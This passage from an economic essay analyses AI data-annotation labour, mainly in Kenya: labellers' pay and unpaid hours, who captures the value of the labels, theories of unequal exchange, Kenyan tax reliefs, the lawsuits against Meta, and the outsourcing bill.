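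These figures mostly cover paid hours, but annotators also do a lot of unpaid work. Women in WageIndicator's survey averaged 20 unpaid hours a month on tasks such as training, administration and contacting clients. If a woman also worked 195 paid hours that month, the unpaid hours would lower her earnings from 87 to 79 cents an hour. Joan Kinyua, the association's president and a former labeller, described people sitting at their laptops for hours without knowing when a task would arrive.

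Employees of outsourcing firms can also work unpaid. Sama's workers told Fairwork that the company hadn't always paid them for correcting tasks, attending meetings or staying late to meet targets. In response, Sama changed its policy to count compulsory activities as paid time. Fairwork accepted this change as enough to award Sama the point for minimum wage in its scoring, though the policy doesn't prove that managers will follow it.

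Between contracts, Sama's workers go "on the bench", which means they wait for a possible renewal without wages or benefits. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes a worker called Lawrence who had spent months on the bench. Someone who earns Sama's minimum wage in Kenya, $238 a month, for nine months and waits for three averages about $179 a month over the year. As of October 2025, Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years.

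Platforms can refuse to pay for work that people have already done. Several Kenyans who had worked for Remotasks, Scale AI's platform, told CBS News that this sometimes happened to them. One of them, Kanyugi, said the platform would close an account the day before payday and accuse its owner of breaking a policy. The workers said they had no way to complain. Scale AI replied that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. Remotasks later shut down in Kenya.

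Suppose a labeller earns $2 for each hour of accepted work. She spends eight hours at her computer, waiting for two and working for six, but the platform rejects one hour's work. She earns $10, or $1.25 for each hour at her computer. The two hours of waiting reduce her hourly earnings without changing her share of the price, because the client doesn't pay for them either. The rejected hour reduces her share only if the platform still charges the client for it. If the platform discards the labels, she loses an hour's pay but the platform doesn't gain it.

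Former Sama employees told CBS News that if they finished a six-month project in three months, they could lose the remaining three months' pay. They said Sama thanked them with a soda and two pieces of fried chicken. Sama denied pushing them to work faster than its clients required. Most of the saving from fast work goes to the client if it pays by the hour, or to the vendor if they have agreed a fixed price for the whole project.

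## Who captures the value once the model is trained

The labels an AI developer buys go into a model that may earn far more than the developer paid for them, so a host country could lose more through a low contract price than through the vendor's profit. Measuring the loss from a low price would require knowing how much of the model's earnings came from the labels.

### The attribution problem

A chatbot needs computing power, researchers, data and annotation, and none of these is worth much without the others. A developer's accounts record what it paid for each, but no accounting rule can establish how much of the revenue each one brought in.

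Suppose a chatbot earns $100 million a year and the developer spent $1 million on annotation. Without any labels, the chatbot would be so unreliable that it would earn only $60 million. The developer could instead have paid $3 million for labels produced by other models.

| Way of counting | Annotation's part |
|---|---:|
| What the developer paid | $1 million |
| What it would cost to replace the annotators | $3 million |
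| What the chatbot would lose without any labels | $40 million |

The replacement cost matters most in bargaining, because the developer has no reason to pay annotators more than $3 million. The $40 million shows how important the labels are, but the method behind it can't be a general rule for dividing the revenue. The chatbot would earn nothing without computing power or without researchers, so by that method each contributed the full $100 million. With the annotators' $40 million, the claims would total $240 million on revenue of $100 million.

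The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a total into shares that always add up to it. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add over every possible order in which the contributors could join, one at a time. If the researchers and the computing supplier count as one party, the annotators add $40 million when they join last and nothing when they join first, so their share is $20 million. If the researchers and the supplier count separately, the annotators come last in only two of the six possible orders, so their share falls to $13.3 million, even though the chatbot and the labels are the same.

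The value attributed to annotators also depends on whether they are counted individually or as a group. If one of a thousand annotators left, the chatbot would earn about as much as before. A single annotator therefore has almost no bargaining power, even though the labels as a whole are worth a great deal.

*The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) argues that labellers receive a "disproportionately tiny portion" of the profits from AI. The paper compares the roughly $8 a day that workers earned at Samasource (now Sama) with the $19 million the company made in 2019. This comparison means little if the $19 million was revenue from which the company still had to pay wages. Even with a reliable profit figure, calling the workers' portion disproportionate requires a rule for what would be proportionate.

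Underpricing is harder to judge in data labelling than in the mines Baran wrote about, because labels made to one developer's instructions have no world price. An investigator who suspects a mining company of selling ore too cheaply to its own refinery can look up the world price of ore.

### Where a developer's money goes

Nobody can say exactly what annotation contributed, but a developer's accounts show who receives the money. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It spent $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. According to Sacra, its revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, which implies that this spending was about $9.9 billion.

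| Spending | For each $100 of revenue |
|---|---:|
| Computing and infrastructure | $58 |
| Pay in shares and matching of employees' donations | $18 |
| Everything else, including cash salaries and annotation | $27 |
| **Total** | **$103** |

Suppliers of chips and computing are the largest recipients, and Anthropic has already promised them much of its future revenue. Nolan puts its spending commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total.

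These payments aren't all surplus, since the suppliers have to buy electricity, buildings and equipment. But Anthropic attributed its loss mainly to computing bought at short notice, at a significantly higher price than under its long-term contracts. The suppliers probably earned some of that extra money because they owned something scarce, as Baran's mine owners did.

OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. It therefore spent about $2.84 for every dollar of revenue. Its investors are in effect paying its suppliers, whose prospects depend on OpenAI buying what it has promised to buy.

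Investors can gain while a company reports a loss. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, and Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the note, and the company records a larger debt while the lender gains the same amount on paper. Over nine months these charges came to $94.3 billion, though the lenders could lose much of these gains if the share price fell before they sold.

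Salaried staff also have a claim on future profits through the shares they receive. Anthropic appears to have given staff roughly $1.1 billion in shares in three months, based on its adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes share-based pay and about $2 billion of charges for matched donations. An annotator who works for a vendor gets no shares in the developer.

Annotation probably accounts for a small part of the revenue. Mercor, the expert-labelling platform, received about $560 million from foundation model companies in the first half of 2026, less than 5% of what Anthropic alone earned in the second quarter.

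Users gain when a chatbot is worth more to them than they pay. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, and its customers saved that money. According to Sacra, 74% of Anthropic's revenue came from about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in a year. Much of users' gain therefore goes first to businesses, which may keep it as profit or pass it on to their own customers.

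An operating loss doesn't refute the charge that a developer extracts value from annotators. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss in the third, because computing was expensive and the company matched its employees' donations. If extraction depended on profit, it would have ended in the third quarter, even though annotators' work and pay need not have changed. The loss is a better answer to the narrower complaint that the company is keeping profits it could share. It also raises the possibility that nobody captures some of the value, since a data centre that never earns back its cost has still used up labour and materials.

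### Who gains from safety annotation

Safety labels earn money indirectly. A bank won't use a chatbot that might insult its customers, so the labels help make the product saleable. They also lower the risk of lawsuits and scandals. If a scandal would cost the developer $500 million, labels that cut the yearly chance of one from 4% to 1% are worth $15 million a year. In most years there would have been no scandal even without the labels, so the accounts would show their cost but not this benefit.

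Other benefits go to people who pay nothing. If a chatbot refuses to write threats for a stalker, the stalker's target is safer even if she has never used it. Suppose the same scandal would also have done $1 billion of harm to users and non-users. The labels then save them $30 million a year on average, but the developer considers this only to the extent that a court or an angry public would make it pay. It may therefore buy less safety annotation than would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

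This makes safety annotation hard to fit into an argument about extraction, since two thirds of the benefit in the example goes to the public. Some of those people may live in the host country, though a Kenyan who uses the chatbot in English probably gets more protection than one who uses it in Swahili. Baran would presumably have thought that a rational society would want labels that prevent threats more than labels that target advertising.

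But the size of the public's gain depends on what the safer chatbot is compared with. Safety labels protect people from risks that chatbots introduced, much as a dam holding back a mine's waste protects a village that was in no danger before the mine opened. The labels also make the chatbot saleable, which increases the number of people it can harm. The public is clearly better off than with an unsafe chatbot, but whether it is better off than with no chatbot depends on everything else the chatbot does.

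### Unequal exchange

Baran looked for transferred surplus mainly in the profits that companies sent home. The economist Arghiri Emmanuel argued that trade could transfer value to rich countries even if companies sent no profits home.

Emmanuel (1975), in *Unequal Exchange Revisited*, assumes that wages depend on history, politics and union strength rather than on the prices of a country's exports. He also assumes that capital moves between countries far more easily than workers do, so competition among investors pulls profit rates towards the same level everywhere. Under these assumptions, low wages can't produce high profits in a poor country for long, because new investors arrive and undercut the existing ones. Low wages lead instead to low export prices, which benefit foreign buyers.

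In one of his examples, country A spends 240 on materials and equipment and 60 on wages, while country B spends 120 and 60. Each produces a surplus of 60. The combined surplus of 120 on total spending of 480 gives a profit rate of 25%, so A's output sells for 300 × 1.25 = 375 and B's for 180 × 1.25 = 225.

Workers in A then win a raise of one third, which brings their wages to 80 and reduces the combined surplus to 100. Total spending is now 500, so the profit rate falls to 20%. A's output sells for 320 × 1.2 = 384 and B's for 180 × 1.2 = 216. Work and wages in B are unchanged, but B has to export about 7% more to pay for the same imports. Emmanuel described this effect by saying that one "sells cheaply because one is poor".

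Annotation fits Emmanuel's assumptions fairly well. Starting a labelling vendor in Nairobi takes little capital, and few labellers there can move to San Francisco. On his account, Kenya would lose even if the vendor made no profit, because low wages would lower the price the developer pays. Baran discussed underpriced exports, but he had in mind companies that sold to their own refineries. Emmanuel's argument also applies to sales between unrelated companies.

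A simple formula for the size of the transfer comes from Kohler (1998), in *The Structure of Global Money and World Tables of Unequal Exchange*:

T = dX − X

X is what a country earned from its exports, and d is how many times that amount it would have earned at a fair price. Kohler based d on the cost of living. In 1995 a given sum of money bought 4.93 times as much in Kenya as the exchange rate implied. Kohler applied this ratio to the $581 million of goods that Kenya exported to rich countries in 1993. After a further adjustment, he put Kenya's loss at $2.6 billion, or 35% of its national product in 1995. This is a doubtful measure of fair export prices, because Kenya's cost of living is low partly due to cheap haircuts and rent, which Kenyans can't export.

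Wages for similar work give a better value of d for annotation. If a worker in a poor country produces a fraction q of what one in a rich country produces in an hour, then:

d = q × (hourly pay in the rich country ÷ hourly pay in the poor country)

Sama's minimum pay in Kenya is about $1.22 an hour, while the British chatbot trainer at a Scale AI subsidiary started at $15.

| Kenyan output per hour, compared with British | Value at the British wage | Transfer per hour |
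|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | $15.00 | $13.78 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $6.28 |
| 25% | $3.75 | $2.53 |
| 8% | $1.22 | about $0 |

The transfer would disappear only if the Kenyan produced as little as about 8% of what the Briton does. The comparison is rough, because the two may not have done the same work and one of the rates is a minimum. It also assumes that the developer would otherwise have paid $15. If a model could do an hour's labelling for $3, hiring a Kenyan as productive as the Briton at $1.22 would save the developer at most $1.78, and the vendor's markup could take some or all of that. By this measure, the transfer shrinks as models get better at labelling, even if wages in Nairobi stay the same.

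The largest estimates cover all trade. Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour (2024), in *Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy*, used tables of trade between industries to trace the labour behind what each country consumes. In 2021 rich countries imported goods and services that took 906 billion hours of work in the rest of the world, and their exports in return took 80 billion. The difference, 826 billion hours, would have cost €16.9 trillion at rich countries' wages for the same skill levels. Wages in poorer countries were 87 to 95% lower for equally skilled work. The 92% gap between the Kenyan and British labelling rates is therefore fairly typical.

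An earlier estimate by Hickel, Sullivan and Zoomkawala, in *Plunder in the post-colonial era*, was $2.2 trillion for the latest year in their data. The two studies use different years and currencies, but most of the gap comes from their different benchmarks. Reddy and Lazardi (2026), in *No drain, no gain?*, object that such estimates assume that workers in rich and poor countries are equally productive and export similar things. They argue that without these assumptions, the method can't determine a fair price. After controlling for the usual causes of growth, they also found that countries with a larger measured drain didn't grow more slowly and often grew faster.

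Hickel and colleagues accept that productivity may explain some of the gap, but they reply that export industries mostly use modern equipment, and that companies move work abroad because it costs less per unit of output as well as per hour. They add that comparing physical productivity makes sense only for identical tasks, and many products from poor countries have no equivalent in rich ones. Annotation is unusual because people in Nairobi and London can label the same photograph.

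### Equal work on the same screen

Mainstream economists have a simpler explanation for the wage gap. A London barber earns far more than a Nairobi barber, though neither cuts hair much faster, because other jobs in London pay more and barbershops have to match them. Wages therefore depend on productivity across the whole local economy and on the best alternatives workers have. On this view, a labeller in Nairobi earns little because other jobs there pay little, and the contract benefits both the labeller and the developer, with no hidden transfer between them.

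Comparing people who do identical remote tasks can separate the effect of productivity on pay from the effect of outside options. If two people produce the same labels at the same speed, their productivity in the job can't explain a difference in pay, but their outside options still can.

Sama's pay scale suggests that location affects pay. The company bases its minimum pay on local living costs, and the minimum is about 8% higher in the Ugandan capital, Kampala, than in the smaller city of Gulu. Venezuela is a stronger case. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed Venezuelans on two international platforms and found that over half had a university degree, often in engineering or computing. Many had started this work after the economy collapsed, because even poorly paid tasks in foreign currency paid better than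 local jobs. The collapse lowered the pay they would accept without making them worse at labelling.

The pattern is different where people in several countries compete for the same tasks. A 2018 study cited by Casilli and colleagues found that about 75% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk lived in the United States and 16% in India. Another study from that year, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that they earned a median of about $2 an hour, partly because they spent so much time looking for tasks and doing work that clients rejected. Only 4% earned more than $7.25, the American minimum wage. If both studies are right, nearly all the Americans on the platform earned less than that. Their pay was close to what Sama's labellers in Nairobi took home three years later.

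Competition from poorer workers thus seems to have narrowed the pay gap by keeping Americans' pay low. Many Americans could accept this because they had other jobs, whereas Indian workers more often relied on the platform as their main income. The same competition helps explain why developers have to pay much more for a particular kind of worker, such as a fluent British trainer.

The evidence supports only the part of the mainstream explanation that attributes annotators' low wages to their lack of better alternatives. It gives little support to the idea that Kenyans earn less because they are worse at labelling. Emmanuel could accept both findings, since he too thought that conditions outside the export industry determined wages. He disagrees with mainstream economists about whether buying labour cheaply from people with few alternatives counts as a transfer of value.

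Mainstream economics can object to low wages if a few large buyers hold them below the competitive level, because workers then get less of the gain from trade. Developing Economics' *COOPT, EMPTY, EVISCERATE* (2025) distinguishes this loss, which comes from a distorted market, from a drain of surplus in the Marxist sense, which can occur in a perfectly competitive one. Evidence that vendors had agreed not to raise pay would establish the market distortion, but payslips could not establish a Marxist drain, because that depends on how one measures value.

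### Value capture and intellectual monopoly

Apple receives no profits from the factories that assemble its phones, because other companies own them. Someone using Baran's method of tracing profits back to the investing company's home country would therefore find no transfer to Apple from these factories. Smith (2012) addresses this problem in *The GDP Illusion*.

Smith uses an Asian Development Bank study to describe an iPhone that sold for $500 and cost $178.96 to make, of which Chinese assembly workers accounted for $6.50. National accounts treat the $321 difference between price and cost as value added in the United States. Smith argues in *Imperialism in the Twenty-First Century* that such figures measure "value captured", the share of the world's output that a company obtains through buying and selling. He thinks much of this value originates with low-paid workers abroad. Like Apple,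 a chatbot developer has no claim on its vendors' profits and records the whole margin on its product as its own.

The examples also show how many people share in what a leading company captures. In 2006 Apple's iPod supported nearly 14,000 jobs in the United States and just over 12,000 production jobs in China. The American workers earned $719 million in total and the Chinese workers $19 million. When the clothing chain H&M sold a Bangladeshi T-shirt in Germany for €4.95, it made 60 cents in profit, while the German state took 79 cents in sales tax. Baran focused mostly on foreign shareholders, but professional staff and governments in rich countries can receive more.

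The iPhone figures are weaker evidence that the gain comes from low wages. According to the same study, assembly would have cost $65 if American workers had done it at ten times the pay, and Apple would still have kept about half of the selling price. Cheap assembly explained about $58 of the $321, or 18%, though cheap labour in the components may have added more. Low wages for safety annotation probably explain an even smaller share of a developer's margin, since the developer could have bought many of its labels at American wages without much effect on its total costs.

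Rotta (2025), in *Value capture and value production in the world economy*, tries to measure the difference between value produced and value captured for 43 countries. His method requires deciding which industries produce value, which brings back the dispute over unproductive labour. *The New Face of Unequal Exchange* makes a less demanding version of the argument, in which the structure of a supply chain determines who benefits when workers become more productive. If Kenyan labellers learn to work twice as fast, the gain can go to consumers as lower prices or to a powerful company as higher rents, and their wages may barely change.

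Cecilia Rikap, an economist who studies large technology companies, gives more weight to monopoly than Smith does. She describes an "intellectual monopoly", in which universities, start-ups and suppliers all help to produce knowledge, but a leading company controls the result and charges others to use it. Annotation seems to fit this description. Each labeller sees a few hundred passages and each vendor sees its own projects, while only the developer knows how the labels work with the rest of the training. The developer can also reuse the labels and train a model on them to do part of the next labelling job.

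The foreign companies Baran described controlled land and minerals, which a government could tax or nationalise because they couldn't leave the country. Kenya has no such power over a model that runs on American servers. Rikap's account explains this better than Baran's, and it also explains how a local vendor could own its offices, employ local managers and still have little influence over what its work is worth.

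Developers may not have a secure monopoly, since Anthropic's price cuts and shrinking margin suggest that it faces serious competition. In the third quarter of 2026, the owners of scarce computing power seem to have had the stronger position, because Anthropic paid them more than half of its revenue and accepted much higher prices for some of what it bought.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue more broadly that companies now turn human relations into data that can be sold, and that this "data colonialism" recreates a colonial form of power (described in *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020). Their account includes the text and pictures that developers collect from people without a contract or payment, which Baran's figures would miss. It fits annotation less well, because annotators sell their work for wages. Mohamed and colleagues are sympathetic to this approach, but warn that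 dividing the world into centres and peripheries can oversimplify people's lives. The comparison with colonial land is weaker still, because people keep the forum posts that a developer copies, while farmers whose land became a plantation could no longer grow food on it.

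## What stays in the host country and who receives it

Probably between $2.60 and $6.30 of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama stayed in Kenya. Baran thought such money did poor countries little good because landowners, merchants and officials took most of it and wasted it. His argument holds only if the industry also leads to little other local investment and powerful local people use their influence to protect the industry.

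### Wages and other local payments

On those estimates, roughly four fifths of the money that stayed in Kenya went to labellers, quality analysts and team leaders as pay and benefits. The rest went to landlords, power and internet companies, and local managers. Platforms need no rented offices and few local managers, but other people can take a share of what annotators earn.

| Recipient | What they supply | Likely size |
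|---|---|---|
| Landlords, power and internet companies, local managers | Offices and supervision | 4–12% of the price on OpenAI's contracts, largely a guess |
| The state | Public services | 2–5% of the price on the same contracts, mostly out of workers' pay |
| Recruiters and subcontractors | Access to foreign buyers | Unknown |
| Sellers of platform accounts | An identity the platform has already approved | Unknown |
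| Currency dealers | Local money in exchange for online earnings | Unknown, but important in Venezuela |

Casilli and colleagues found that annotators in Venezuela use the black market or cryptocurrency to turn their earnings into money they can spend, because the country restricts currency exchange. Account sellers can also affect how much stays in a country. Suppose an annotator earns $5 an hour through a rented account and gives $1.50 of it to the account's owner. The local share doesn't change if the owner lives in the same country, but if he lives in Texas, $1.50 leaves without appearing as profit in any vendor's books.

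Baran's charge of waste fits this pattern poorly. Few of the annotators in WageIndicator's Kenyan survey earned enough to cover their living and working costs. People in that position spend most of their pay on food, rent and transport, which Baran counted as essential consumption rather than surplus. They invest little, mainly because they have little left over, whereas Baran's landlords had plenty to invest and bought mansions instead. His fourth condition could still hold where a local owner makes a large profit.

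### Who owns the vendors

Hardly any of Kenya's well-known data-labelling vendors are locally owned. Sama is American, and so are most of the platforms that recruit Kenyans. In the Philippines, one of the larger employers in the trade is TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company founded by two Americans. India has more local ownership, partly because it already had a large software and outsourcing industry. NextWealth has its head office in Bengaluru and labels data in smaller Indian cities. But iMerit, which has Indian-born founders and most of its workers in India, has its head office in California, so a founder's origins don't reliably show where the profits go.

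Madagascar is the clearest case of local ownership. Casilli and colleagues mostly studied small Malagasy companies, some of them partly informal, that hire people for large contracts with French start-ups. A Malagasy owner can keep any profit and spend it in Antananarivo, but the French clients control the work closely and leave very few middle-management jobs for local people. Many of the intermediaries that handle administration and technical work for European clients are in Morocco and Tunisia, so part of what a French client pays for African labelling goes there rather than to France or Madagascar.

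This resembles Best's planter, who owned his estate but relied on an overseas merchant to find buyers. Local ownership of the vendor changes less than it might seem to. If Sama had been Kenyan-owned and made a 10% profit on OpenAI's contracts, another $1.25 an hour would have stayed in Kenya, or about $15,000 over the project. A Kenyan owner might have used it to start another business in Nairobi, which an American shareholder would be less likely to do. But $15,000 is far too little to support the kind of class Baran described, which had land, monopolies and accounts abroad.

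### Middlemen and Baran's merchants

The middlemen who recruit Kenyans to label video for Chinese companies are closer to Baran's merchants, most of whom earned little individually. A middleman needs only a phone, a WhatsApp group and a contact at the buyer, and he can profit while taking only a small part of the price. If he keeps 5 cents for each hour of labelling and has 100 people working ten hours a day, he makes $50 a day, about nine times the $5.42 that a labeller can earn in up to 12 hours.

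The comparison does not hold for debt. Baran's peasants had borrowed from the trader against their next crop, so they couldn't easily sell it to anyone else. A labeller who owes the middleman nothing can leave his WhatsApp group whenever she finds something better. He has power over her because she lacks other work and because he has contact with the buyer, whom she may not be able to name.

### What the Kenyan state collects

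Baran's oil states took money directly from foreign companies. Kenya has partly given up the equivalent claim through its export processing zone (EPZ) scheme, which gives tax relief to companies that produce for export. Sama's Kenyan subsidiary appears as "Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited" in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023) and the Court of Appeal's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). Majorel Kenya Limited, which took over Facebook's content moderation from Sama, does not have "EPZ" in its name.

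Companies in Kenya's zones have usually paid no corporate income tax for ten years and then 25% for another ten, compared with a standard rate of 30%. They have also been exempt from value added tax (VAT) and import duty on their equipment, and for the first ten years they have paid no withholding tax on dividends to foreign owners. Sama's name is good evidence that it joined the scheme. How much it saved depends on when its ten years began and how much profit it reported in Kenya, and the judges had no reason to discuss either.

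A vendor has some control over which country it reports its profit in. If an American parent company signs the contract and pays its Kenyan subsidiary for the labelling, it can set a price that leaves the subsidiary with little profit. The mining companies Baran described could do the same by selling ore cheaply to their own refineries.

Most of what Kenya collects therefore comes from the workers. The table below gives estimates of Kenya's receipts for each hour that OpenAI paid for, using the earlier range for the whole team's pay. Deductions take 12% of pay, the gap between $1.50 before tax and $1.32 after. The estimates assume that Sama was in its tax holiday and that workers spend everything they take home, a third of it on goods that carry Kenya's 16% VAT.

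| | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team's pay before tax | $1.90 | $4.00 |
| Deductions from pay | $0.23 | $0.48 |
| VAT on what the workers buy | $0.08 | $0.16 |
| Tax on Sama's profit | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| **Total for the state** | **$0.31** | **$0.64** |
| **Share of $12.50** | **2%** | **5%** |

Ending the tax holiday would bring Kenya little. If the subsidiary reported a profit of 10% on its Kenyan costs, tax at the standard rate would add 8 to 19 cents an hour. Taking half the profits, as in Venezuela's 1943 oil bargain, would also yield little. If the profit on OpenAI's contracts were 10%, half of it would be about 62 cents an hour, or 5% of the price. In the earlier example, the Venezuelan state received 30% of oil export earnings. The shares differ because an oil field can produce profits far above its costs for decades, whereas most of what a labelling vendor charges covers the cost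 of people's time.

A royalty is also a payment for something the state owns. Kenya's government owns the country's minerals but not its citizens' working hours. The closest substitute for a royalty would be a tax on exported labels, and workers would probably bear part of that tax through lower pay.

In 2025 Sama had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya. If all of them earned the company's minimum salary of $238 a month, its payroll there would have been about $8.6 million a year. Deductions of 12% would have brought the government about $1 million, or around 2 cents per Kenyan. Kuwait, by comparison, received more than $1,100 per person from oil in 1954. So even if Kenyan officials wasted all their revenue from Sama, the country would have lost very little potential investment.

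Other governments also offer reliefs. Foreign investors in Madagascar's computing services have benefited from a free-zone regime, according to Tubaro and colleagues. Kenya has continued to compete in this way. On 11 May 2026 President William Ruto signed new laws on income tax, special economic zones and technology parks, according to Citizen Digital's *President Ruto signs Income Tax, Special Economic Zones and Technopolis Bills* (2026). State House Kenya's *President Ruto Assents to Income Tax, SEZ and Technopolis Bills* presents them as a way to attract investors, and one of the changes exempts some transfers of property from capital gains tax.

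### Suing Meta in Kenya

Courts can also affect how much money stays in a country, because they decide which companies workers can claim compensation from. The main Kenyan cases involve Facebook content moderators at Sama, whose position was much like that of Sama's labellers. In May 2022 a former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, over pay, working conditions and the lack of mental health support. Another 183 moderators sued in March 2023 after Meta ended Sama's contract. They said that Sama had dismissed them unfairly and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

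Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company that did not trade in Kenya or employ the moderators. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Meta had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. That tax applied to what Meta sold in Kenya and would not have covered labels bought there.

Labour court judges refused to remove Meta from either case, and on 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal of Kenya dismissed its appeals. The appeal judges left it to a trial to decide whether Meta did business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators, since both facts were disputed. An earlier ruling had called Meta the moderators' "true employer" (Nothias, 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*), but the Court of Appeal did not decide whether that was correct. The moderators can therefore pursue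 their claims against Meta in Kenya, but they have not yet proved that it owes them anything.

*Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) reports that the same judges also ruled against the moderators that month, lifting orders that had stopped Sama from making them redundant. Mediation under a former chief justice had already failed. In November 2026, more than 100 former workers were still seeking redress, according to *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa).

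Which company workers can sue matters because a labelling subsidiary may own little more than computers and office furniture. If the subsidiary closes, a judgment against it could be worth almost nothing. A judgment against Meta would give workers a claim on the company that can most easily pay.

### The outsourcing bill

In December 2024, three months after the appeal judgment, Ruto told a public meeting in Nairobi that Sama had planned to move to Uganda because of its troubles in Kenya. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) reports that he promised outsourcing firms that a change in the law meant "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". He said he wanted Kenya to attract outsourcing jobs as India and the Philippines had done. The government's supporters had introduced a bill to change the law, but Parliament had not passed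 it.

Clause 10 of Kenya's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* counts people who work remotely or on site for an outsourcing firm as employees. Clause 11 makes the firm responsible for any claim that an employee brings under the contract, and stops it from arguing in its defence that somebody else benefited from the work. Both clauses are cited from the version that the Kenya Gazette published in November 2024, as reproduced by the parliamentary monitoring site Mzalendo (2024).

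Reports describe these clauses in opposite ways. Mutemi says the bill gives technology companies immunity, while TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes it as making vendors liable to their workers. The published text supports TechCabal's account of vendors' liability. It also contradicts Ruto's promise, because the bill would make Sama easier to sue.

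The clauses could harm workers by giving clients a better legal argument than they have now, although the bill doesn't mention immunity for them. A company like Meta could argue that Parliament had placed all responsibility on the vendor, and that Meta couldn't be an employer because it had signed no contract with the worker. Judges might reject this, particularly since the moderators base their cases on constitutional rights, which an ordinary law can't remove.

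The proposed change would probably do little for people who work through platforms. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, said it would recognise remote workers whom the existing law had overlooked, according to *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (Rotich, 2026). But an annotator who works through a platform as an independent contractor has no employment contract on which to base a claim. Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement, wants clause 10 to cover people hired online, according to *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026).

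The Senate passed the bill on 7 August 2025. Workers' groups said that senators had ignored four detailed submissions from them, and 36 petitioners asked the High Court to stop the bill. Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed their petition in June 2026 because the bill was not yet law and the National Assembly could still change or reject it (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). In early July the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, with debate due to resume on 28 July. It was not among the six bills that Ruto signed on 26 November (Rotich, 2026, *Ruto Signs Six Bills Into Law*), so it probably remains a bill.

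### Who counts as a comprador

The word "comprador" is useful only if it excludes some people on the vendors' side of this dispute, though critics could easily apply it to all of them. A strict test is whether a person would lose most of their income or power if the foreign business left.

The Kenyan manager of a foreign vendor's Nairobi office passes the test if no local employer would pay her nearly as much. Her accountant doesn't pass if he could move to a Kenyan bank next month for the same salary. Neither has done anything wrong by taking the job. To meet Baran's sixth condition, the manager would also have to use her influence to protect the arrangement.

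There is some evidence of such influence. The High Court petitioners blamed the bill on intense lobbying by large technology companies and their local outsourcing agents, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That is one side's accusation in a lawsuit, but the bill's sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, himself said that it collected changes that businesses had requested and the trade ministry had compiled, the news site Kenyans.co.ke reports. Those businesses weren't all outsourcing firms, since the bill also covers housing, land and counterfeit goods.

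Cheruiyot and Ruto probably fail the test even though they back the bill. Their power comes from voters and their party, and in a country where many graduates can't find work, promising jobs is politically useful whatever the employer's nationality. The answer would change if a vendor had financed their campaigns or rented its offices from them, but public accounts of the bill give no evidence of either.

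Whether someone is a comprador depends on where their income and power come from, and one policy is weak evidence of that. A labour minister who requires vendors to give annotators permanent contracts after a year is the opposite of a comprador if her support comes from unions and voters. But if her family owned an outsourcing firm with American clients, she might favour the same rule because it would drive cheaper competitors out of business. She would then be a comprador even though she had raised labour standards.

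The sixth condition holds to the extent that senior politicians have used their influence on the vendors' behalf, but Baran's description of a government that foreign business keeps in power does not fit Kenya. President Ruto had promised outsourcing firms that nobody would sue them, yet one of the laws he signed in November 2026 requires employers to give breastfeeding mothers breaks, a private room and flexible hours. Kenya's judges have also repeatedly ruled against one of the world's richest companies.

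### Suppliers, skills and new firms

Baran's fifth condition is that the industry has few linkages, and the easiest linkage to judge is what it purchases. A labelling office rents space and buys electricity, internet access and perhaps meals and transport, but it usually imports its computers and software. Kihaki reports in *MPs pass Local Content Bill to boost local industries* that Kenya's National Assembly passed a bill in November 2026 to bring more business to local manufacturers and suppliers. Even if such a law covered outsourcing firms, they would have few purchases to redirect.

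Skills could matter more, because a labeller takes them with her when she leaves. In Madagascar, three quarters of the workers in the four-country study had been through higher education, and many saw data work as their first step into a formal job. Casilli and colleagues found that workers often moved sideways, for example from annotation to content moderation, but that the companies offered few ways up. Workers hoped for jobs closer to their training, but the labour market had few. In Venezuela, annotators taught one another in online groups to find suitable tasks and understand what clients wanted, though most of what they learned was probably useful only on the platforms.

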